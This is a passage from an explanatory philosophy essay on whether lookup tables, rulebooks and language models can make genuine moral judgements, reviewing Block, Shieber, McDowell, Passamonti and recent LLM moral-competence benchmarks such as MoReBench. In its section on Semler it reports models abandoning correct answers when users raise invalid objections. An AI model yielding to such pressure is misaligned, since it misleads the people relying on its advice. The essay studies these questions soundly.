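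In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) shortens the limit further by accounting for the time signals take to cross a large machine. He calculates that a table filling the universe could sustain a conversation for 36.6 seconds, but its furthest entries would be billions of light years away. If the machine must also fetch each reply in time to use it, the figure falls to 26.9 seconds, or 18.0 on the surface-area limit. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre could last 5.6 seconds. He concludes that a conversation this short isn't a Turing test.

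The hospital's table does little better. If each "tell" or "do not tell" takes up one bit, a universe of 10²⁰⁰ bits can hold a table that takes every earlier query into account for up to 33 queries of twenty features each. With the original three features, the limit is 221 queries, which a ward that asked three questions a day would pass within eleven weeks. The technician could save space by basing each answer on only the current query and the two before it. With three features, the table would then need just 2⁹ = 512 entries, but a patient's first refusal would no longer affect the answer by the fourth query.

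Shieber's calculation applies to a machine that stores each reply separately, but not to Block's mixture of trees and tricks, because one trick can serve in countless conversations. Such a mixture might talk for an hour without breaking any law of physics, and we would still have to examine it to decide whether it was intelligent. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and allows that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed.

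### Whether morality can be written down as rules

Codifiability is the claim that what morality requires can be written down in full as rules or entries. The philosopher John McDowell denies that rules can do this. He describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. She stays with a friend because she sees that the friend needs company, and she neither has nor needs another reason. McDowell doesn't think a code could replace this sensitivity, because however carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case. For example, the hospital's two-sentence rulebook fails when a patient has a violent brother. The hospital can add an exception for violence, but the exception fails when a patient falsely claims violence out of spite.

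McDowell supports this with Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might write 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, and insist that he is going on in the same way. Repeating the rule won't help, because he thinks he is following it. We agree about what comes next because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and the wording of the rule can't replace that sense. If even arithmetic depends on it, we should expect judgments about kindness to depend on it too.

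*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on McDowell, discusses hard cases, where obligations conflict and people run out of reasons to give each other. If moral thinking consisted of deducing verdicts from principles, anyone who was stuck would simply not be clever enough to apply the principles they already had, and the case wouldn't really be hard. So if some cases really are hard, deduction can't settle them.

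Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality reduces to rules because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The brother's wish to know the diagnosis usually counts in favour of telling him, but it counts against telling him if he wants to know so that he can blackmail the patient. This goes further than the observation that reasons can outweigh each other, and it is a problem for the scoresheet, which adds 2 points for a risk to the relative whatever else is true. Dancy concludes that good moral thinking doesn't need general principles, a view known as particularism.

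Some philosophers think these attacks are unfair to rules. *Virtues and rules* describes complaints about "algorithmic" or "mechanical" procedures in ethics as one of contemporary philosophy's best-known rhetorical tropes. It also quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that people will submit to any rule that frees them from "the Tyranny of Caprice and Chance". Hospitals, for example, have good reason to want rules, because a patient's privacy shouldn't depend on who is working that night. A rule can also state what counts for or against an action and leave the weighing to someone's judgement. McDowell's objection has less force against rules of this kind, but a device that had only these rules couldn't reach a verdict, because it would have no way to do the weighing.

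Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue against autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgement can't be reduced to a procedure that a computer could follow. They conclude that a computer can't make the judgements a soldier has to make before killing someone. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) takes nearly the opposite view. He draws on similarities between the structures of law and morality, and argues that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate it, including, by implication, the law of war.

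The weak point in the argument against machines is the step from moral rules to procedures in general. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face, yet software recognises faces by doing arithmetic on the brightness of pixels, and no step in the arithmetic is a rule about faces. Likewise, a computer might judge cases well by a procedure that contained no moral principles. To exclude this, Purves and his colleagues would have to show that no procedure could match good moral judgement, and McDowell's and Dancy's examples don't show that. Their separate argument that even a machine that chose correctly wouldn't act for the right reasons doesn't depend on whether morality can be codified.

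### Why a table can do without rules

The table is in a better position than the rulebook because it requires only a verdict for each case, not rules. McDowell and Dancy both think a wise person can reach a verdict in each case. If the number of cases within some limit is finite, the list of her verdicts is also finite.

The table can also handle Dancy's examples. Three yes-or-no features give eight rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the verdict column, and the disclosure table could store any of them. A scoresheet that adds up points for the three features can produce only 104 of the 256, whatever points the technician chooses. It can't produce any column in which a fact favours telling in one situation and counts against it in another. The table can print "tell" in one row and "do not tell" in the next even if no one could state a general reason for the difference.

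A list of decisions can be possible even if nobody can work out its entries. Pruss (2024) imagines a machine that answers as a woman named Alice would. He needs to assume only that, for every conversation of reasonable length, there is a fact about what Alice would say next. A finite list of her answers is then possible, even though nobody knows what is on it and the universe is too small to hold it.

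The assumption may fail in hard cases. If the ethicist could have gone either way about a patient, depending on which consideration occurred to her first, there may be no fact about what she would have decided. The table could still contain one of the decisions she might have made, which would be as good as the one the ward would have got from her. But it couldn't provide a fresh look at the patient, which some admirers of McDowell might say is the whole point of consulting her.

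McDowell's doubt also applies to using the table. The second column records whether the relative is at risk, and a nurse has to decide whether a chance of one in ten thousand counts. No row covers that decision, and if the technician added a definition of "at risk", she would have to interpret that too. An exhaustive table avoids this problem if it accepts whatever the nurse types, or pictures from a camera, so that she has nothing to classify. Block's argument about Martians with eyes like film cameras shows that the number of such inputs is finite. But it is vastly larger than the number of rows in a table with neat columns, so a table that avoids the doubt about codifiability is even less feasible.

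If morality came down to a few rules, a short rulebook could replace the table. In general, the fewer patterns there are among the right verdicts, the harder it is to shorten the list. For twenty features, there are 2^1,048,576 ways to fill in the verdict column, but fewer than 2^1,000,000 rulebooks shorter than a million bits. So almost none of the possible columns have a rulebook much shorter than the column.

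The ethicist's own decisions are presumably among the exceptions. She learned from a limited number of cases and could still judge patients unlike any she had met, so whatever she used must have fitted inside her head. It can't have been a separate entry for every case, though it needn't have been a set of moral rules that anyone could state.

### The halting problem

According to a different argument, some machines can't be moral agents however much storage they have. It relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

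Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to machines that work out general moral principles from examples of human behaviour. He imagines a drone on its way to destroy aircraft at a military base. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising other damage and respecting international law. It has already settled on the strike when civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields, and it has to reconsider. If its calculation never ended, it would carry on and hit the base without having made a new decision. Passamonti says that the halting problem makes it impossible to build a second machine, the "Moral Checking Machine", to confirm that the drone will always reach a decision. Since he thinks that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that the drone isn't one.

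Turing's result doesn't support this. He showed that no checker works for *all* programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program always stops, and they often do. Passamonti's own example of a solvable problem is finding the prime numbers between 1 and 1000, a search that ends because there are only a thousand numbers to try. Reading a table ends for the same reason. The hospital device has to check at most eight rows, and even an exhaustive table, though absurdly large, is finite. A Moral Checking Machine for tables would be easy to build, since it could output "yes, it will stop" for every table.

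Passamonti says his conclusion holds for any machine that learns its principles from data, including neural networks. But an ordinary network of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps to produce each output, so it always stops if the number of outputs is limited. For other programs, engineers can add a timer that makes the drone abort if it hasn't decided within two seconds. Passamonti could reply that an automatic default isn't a moral decision. That seems right, but a person who freezes hasn't made a moral decision either. He says that a human operator would always decide, which is hard to believe for anyone who has watched people under pressure. Nobody can prove in advance that a nurse will make up her mind, so if moral agency required such a guarantee, there might not be any moral agents.

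The argument doesn't cover the hospital's devices anyway. Passamonti leaves open what the halting problem means for machines whose designers wrote the moral rules themselves, which would include the rulebook, and for machines that do no moral reasoning but behave safely because of how engineers built them.

His drone does illustrate a real problem, since it might take too long to decide. The computation theorist Scott Aaronson observes that almost all the problems we want to solve are computable in Turing's sense, and that the real question is which we can compute efficiently. A drone that compared every possible sequence of ten choices would face the same exponential growth as the table.

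### If nobody could build the table

Even if Shieber is right that the universe is too small for an exhaustive table to exist, a behaviourist who says that being a moral agent consists only in having the right capacities must still say whether such a table would be one, because the claim covers possible machines as well as actual ones. The same applies to anyone who defines reasons-responsiveness purely by what a system would do in other circumstances.

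The impossibility of such a table does help behaviourists on the weaker reading, who treat good conduct as evidence. If no machine could look up enough replies to last even a minute of unrestricted conversation, then a system that answers unpredictable questions well for an hour must have some way of applying what it has stored to new cases. It might use a rulebook, a scoresheet, a collection of tricks or something much more like the ethicist's judgement, and the impossibility of the table doesn't help us tell which.

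Excellent advice is much better evidence against a lookup table when nobody could have predicted the questions. Nurses mostly ask about the same few kinds of case, and an ordinary computer can easily store a million verdicts. If the unknown adviser on the ward's text line had given excellent advice for a year, but only on familiar questions, the answers could still have come from a modest table.

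## How tests can tell stored verdicts from judgement

The unknown adviser on the ward's text line might well be a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train such models on huge amounts of human writing, including advice columns, court judgments, ethics textbooks and strangers' arguments about who behaved badly, and then usually on people's ratings of the models' answers. A language model's moral answers therefore come from a record of human judgement far larger than the ethicist's table, though the model doesn't store that record as a list of rows.

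Suppose a nurse describes the marathon runner's case and the model advises her to phone the brother. The model may have recalled the answer from a textbook that discusses almost the same case. It may have imitated the way people write about confidentiality, with a sentence about balancing privacy against serious harm that would fit many other patients. Or it may have worked out that the brother is in danger and that nobody has time to go back to the patient. Whichever it did, the nurse could read the same words, and so could the volunteers who rate machine advice so highly.

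### The facsimile problem

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling stored verdicts from judgement the facsimile problem. A later paper, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), describes it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), also later, describes it as the concern that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. These descriptions call for different tests. A tester can ask new questions to catch a model that reproduces old answers, and ask the same question in several ways to catch one that has no stable commitments.

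Haas and colleagues propose testing models with questions they haven't seen, written so that the obvious guess is wrong, according to the news site of the university where one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, teaches (UAB Reporter, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Ordinary exams can't separate the two, because the questions are probably in a model's training data, along with experts' commentary. The group's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that matched this case to the nearest familiar topic might object to incest, although artificial insemination doesn't involve sex between relatives.

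They also want testers to put the same case in different words and formats. In one study they cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Finally, testers should change details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie keeps a surprise party secret. Whether the lie comes on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

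Even with better questions, testers have to decide whose norms a competent answer should reflect, because moral norms vary between cultures. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### One change at a time

The hospital's devices show what such changes can reveal. Suppose the technician builds a phrase matcher that stores thousands of the nurses' old messages with the ethicist's replies. For each new message, it finds the stored message that shares the most words and prints that message's reply. One stored message reads: "The patient refuses. His brother may have the same heart condition and is running a marathon tomorrow." The reply is "tell".

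| What the tester changes | The ethicist | The phrase matcher | The disclosure table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | tell | tell | tell |
| "He won't let us ring his brother, who has a big race first thing and could have the same dodgy heart" | tell | depends on what else it has stored | tell |
| "Tomorrow" becomes "next month" | do not tell | tell | do not tell |
| The patient is in bed 9 | tell | tell | tell |
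| The patient is hiding from his brother, who has been violent | would presumably reconsider | tell | tell |

The message about next month differs from the stored one by only a word or two, yet it needs the opposite verdict. The chatty message needs the same verdict as the stored one, though they share few words. A system that relies on wording will therefore tend to misjudge both messages, and a tester can discover this without looking inside it.

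The disclosure table gets both right, but only because a nurse reads the message and turns it into three yes/no answers. To expose this, the tester has to mention a fact the table has no column for, such as the brother's violence.

A test needs both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. Of the twelve pairs of situations that differ in one feature, seven should get the same verdict and five should get different ones. A tape that plays "tell" every time gets all seven right, and a tester who tried only those would give it full marks, but it gets the other five wrong. A device that changed its answer whenever anything changed would get those five right and the seven wrong.

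One failure doesn't prove that a system merely stores verdicts, because wording affects people's judgements too. A tester needs to know how often sensible people would make mistakes on the same questions.

### Finding what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. The vast majority used ready-made scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant facts, so the model does not have to identify them. They also focused on whether the model's verdict was accurate, and most compared it with a supposedly correct answer, even though reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues recommend giving models unfiltered information instead of ready-made scenarios, and scoring them on reasonableness and consistency.

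The disclosure table is an extreme case of a ready-made scenario, since its columns list exactly which three facts the nurse should look for. Published test cases also point to the relevant facts, but less openly. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, uses verbs such as "steal" and "save", and ends with a question that makes it clear there is a dilemma. The details that remain probably all matter, so a model doesn't have to pick out the relevant ones.

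Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this helps. They asked models to do five things with each case:

- identify the morally relevant features;
- say how important each one is;
- explain why it matters;
- reach an overall judgement;
- say what further information would be useful.

They gave the tasks to six models, all since overtaken by newer ones: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The first experiment used twelve cases from published research. The researchers also collected answers from members of the public and kept the best one for each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

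For the second experiment, the researchers took twelve stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language, and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. They added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. The other three models and the philosophers were about as good as the public. Gemini was better than the public at noticing missing information, which the nurse would want from an adviser that didn't yet know why the patient was refusing.

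The differences were moderate. Kilov and colleagues report them as log-odds, and Claude's −0.35 means its list of features would beat the human one in about 41 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o's 0.33 in the first experiment corresponds to about 58 per cent. The human answers were the best of several, so an average member of the public would presumably have done worse.

The experiments also don't show why the models' advantage disappeared, because the stories in the second experiment were both unfamiliar and cluttered. The models may have remembered the published cases, or the clutter may have distracted them, and either could explain the change on its own. Testing familiar cases with clutter and unfamiliar cases without it would help separate these explanations. Only the first has much to do with stored verdicts. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the stories it was then tested on.

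### Marking the reasoning

Giving the right reasons by luck is much harder than getting a verdict of "tell" or "do not tell" right by luck, so *MoReBench* (2025) marks the reasons. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios. In some the model advises a person, and in others it decides for itself, for instance as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Moral philosophers and others with comparable experience wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers, at least twenty per scenario, and gave each a weight from −3 to +3.

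In the marathon runner case, an answer might gain 3 points for mentioning the danger to the brother and 2 for asking whether anyone can speak to the patient again tonight, and lose 3 for advising the nurse to announce the diagnosis to the whole family. Scores range from 0, for an answer that meets every negative criterion and no positive one, to 100 for the reverse. Another language model marks the answers, after the researchers compared its marks with those of human experts on a sample.

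The *MoReBench* benchmark partly protects against memorised answers, because its makers planned to publish only half of the scenarios. But many of the scenarios come from existing collections, so a model may have seen similar ones. The tested models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced. *MoReBench* concludes that the tested models' moral reasoning was lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and coding predicted how well it would do.

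Strong models' ordinary answers met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the criteria themselves partly explain these scores. When they asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had, lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44 per cent of the original criteria too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had these rewritten, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

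One reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the thirteen models. Another is how well very small models did. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points when it wrote a list, though it scored only 54 for its ordinary answers. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89 and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know a lot about morality. They may be right, but the results also suggest that a model can do well by listing the considerations that usually come up, which is a large part of what a good imitation would do.

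Nobody knows what a typical person would score. *MoReBench* provides the closest thing to a human result, from a check on thirty cases in which experts wrote analyses of about 500 words to see whether the marking favoured one conclusion. It didn't, but the high-quality analyses scored only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A model that falls well short of full marks therefore isn't necessarily worse than a thoughtful person.

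*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, argues that they have made more progress in testing what models value than in testing whether models can work out what those values require. Almost any model will write that privacy and the brother's life both matter, but it's harder to say whether a one-in-ten-thousand risk to him would justify the phone call.

### Distractions

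The studies disagree about how easily irrelevant material changes models' moral judgements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* covers older models, including Llama 2, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Very slight changes to the labels in the question were enough to alter the models' apparent preferences. Zhu and Lazar also cite work by Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

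A more recent test gave a more favourable result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 short stories that GPT-5.4 wrote about moral problems. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each story. They repeated the task after the researchers added an unrelated emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or somebody else's chat history.

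To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale where 1 is the maximum similarity, lists for unrelated stories averaged 0.61, while lists for the same story with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller and older model did far worse, with some results no better than for unrelated stories, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

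An average similarity score may not detect small differences between two lists of features. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case on the ward, then leaves out the brother's violence when the nurse adds some gossip about the canteen. If the other nine match perfectly and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.6, the average is still 0.96, even though the omission could be fatal for the patient.

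The researchers point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list every time. Such a model would be a more articulate version of the tape that always says "tell". The test makes only changes that shouldn't matter, so it includes nothing like moving the marathon to next month. It also has models list features rather than make decisions, which may explain why its result differs from Shaw's. A model could list the same features after an emotional anecdote and still weigh them differently.

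### Semler and Porter on existing systems

None of these studies claims to show that a language model is a moral agent. Semler thinks machines could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones are not. She argues that existing machines aren't agents at all, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally, and that they have only a minimal degree of the moral competence that moral agency would require.

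She grants that chatbots are sensitive to some moral features of a conversation, since they notice offensive language and refuse some harmful requests. Her main doubt is whether they treat those features as moral reasons. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and she compares a model trained this way to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet isn't a moral one, and in her view all of a chatbot's reasons are of this kind. She also discusses a study in which GPT-4 did as well as graduate students on a questionnaire about moral development. The theory behind the questionnaire is well known, so the model's training data probably contained examples of high-scoring answers. Giving a moral reason also doesn't show that the reason affected the decision.

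Porter reaches the opposite conclusion by setting conditions only on what a system does. The system must weigh options, keep its decisions in line with its values, adjust them when it gets new information, and notice and resolve inconsistencies. Porter tested four models available in 2024, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on a case in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Each model rated both outcomes from −100 to +100 and chose one. Porter then told the model that the passenger was its mother, and added pedestrians until it would sacrifice her. Next, Porter told it that friends disapproved of its choice. Finally, Porter asked it to review all its decisions and correct any inconsistencies.

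A language model has no mother, but its training data contains many stories about people who must choose between a relative and strangers, so it could change its answer in the expected direction by continuing a familiar kind of story. The final instruction to look for inconsistencies also indicates what sort of reply would be suitable. Porter's results fit skilful imitation about as well as they fit the hypothesis that the models respond to reasons.

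Semler and Porter also interpret much the same behaviour in opposite ways. Porter counts adjusting to social pressure as a sign of responsiveness to reasons. Semler cites a study in which models gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections, and takes this as a sign that the models understood little. Whether a change of mind is a good sign depends on what caused it. The nurse learns something about whether she should phone the brother if a colleague tells her that he has been violent, but not if the colleague tells her that everyone will be cross with her for phoning. A better experiment would use both remarks and check that only the one about violence changes the model's advice.

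Some of Semler's evidence is out of date. She cites the failures of 2023 and 2024 models at chess and at two-step questions, such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition", but current systems solve problems with far more steps. The later studies of moral features also make it hard to argue that language models notice only crude things such as racist words. Her point about pushback needs fresh tests on current models.

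Semler's argument about training doesn't depend on how well the models perform, so better scores don't refute it. But it isn't conclusive, because parents also begin by praising and scolding, and a child who at first shares her toys to please her father may later share them because her friend is sad. Semler replies that children learn to reflect critically on moral principles, while systems trained the way chatbots are don't seem able to. Whether she is right depends on what training has produced inside the model, and knowing what the developers rewarded isn't enough to settle that.

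Some people would add that a language model can't learn from experience. Developers normally fix its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, before the public uses it. If a nurse's argument changes its answer on Monday, its parameters will still be the same when another nurse uses it on Tuesday. Gudmunsen would count this against its being an agent, because he requires an agent's rules of operation to be able to change with experience. Fixed parameters are weaker evidence that the model doesn't respond to reasons during a conversation, since a person with severe amnesia could listen to the nurse, see why the brother should know, and forget it by morning.

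### What answers can't show

Tests are good at exposing a partial table. Suppose a device stores the right verdict for half of all possible yes/no questions and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. It has a 75 per cent chance of getting a random question right, and about a 1 in 315 chance of getting twenty right in a row. A device that stores nine-tenths of the verdicts would get all twenty right 36 per cent of the time, but would get a hundred right only about once in 170 tries. This works only if the tester chooses from all the possible questions, not just the familiar ones.

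An exhaustive table would pass all these tests, however many questions she asked within its limit. A table that large is physically impossible, which is a good reason to think that no adviser on the text line is one, but the answers alone could not show this.

The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is also output, and a table could store a page of it next to each verdict. *MoReBench* scores this reasoning because it may seem to show how a model reaches its verdict, though for models from companies such as OpenAI, outsiders generally see only a summary that the system generates afterwards. A tester with access to the full text could edit it halfway through, replacing "tomorrow" with "next month", and see whether the verdict changes. This would identify a model whose verdict didn't depend on what it had written, but an exhaustive table could have an entry for the edited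 page too.

Telling stored verdicts from judgement requires examining or altering the mechanism itself. The technician's correction to the table changed only one row, but his correction to the scoresheet also changed the verdict in a second situation. With a language model, researchers would have to find the part of the model that represents the patient's refusal, weaken it, and then ask about new patients. If the model's advice about all of them shifted in a sensible pattern, it would be using the refusal as a consideration rather than just looking up a verdict.
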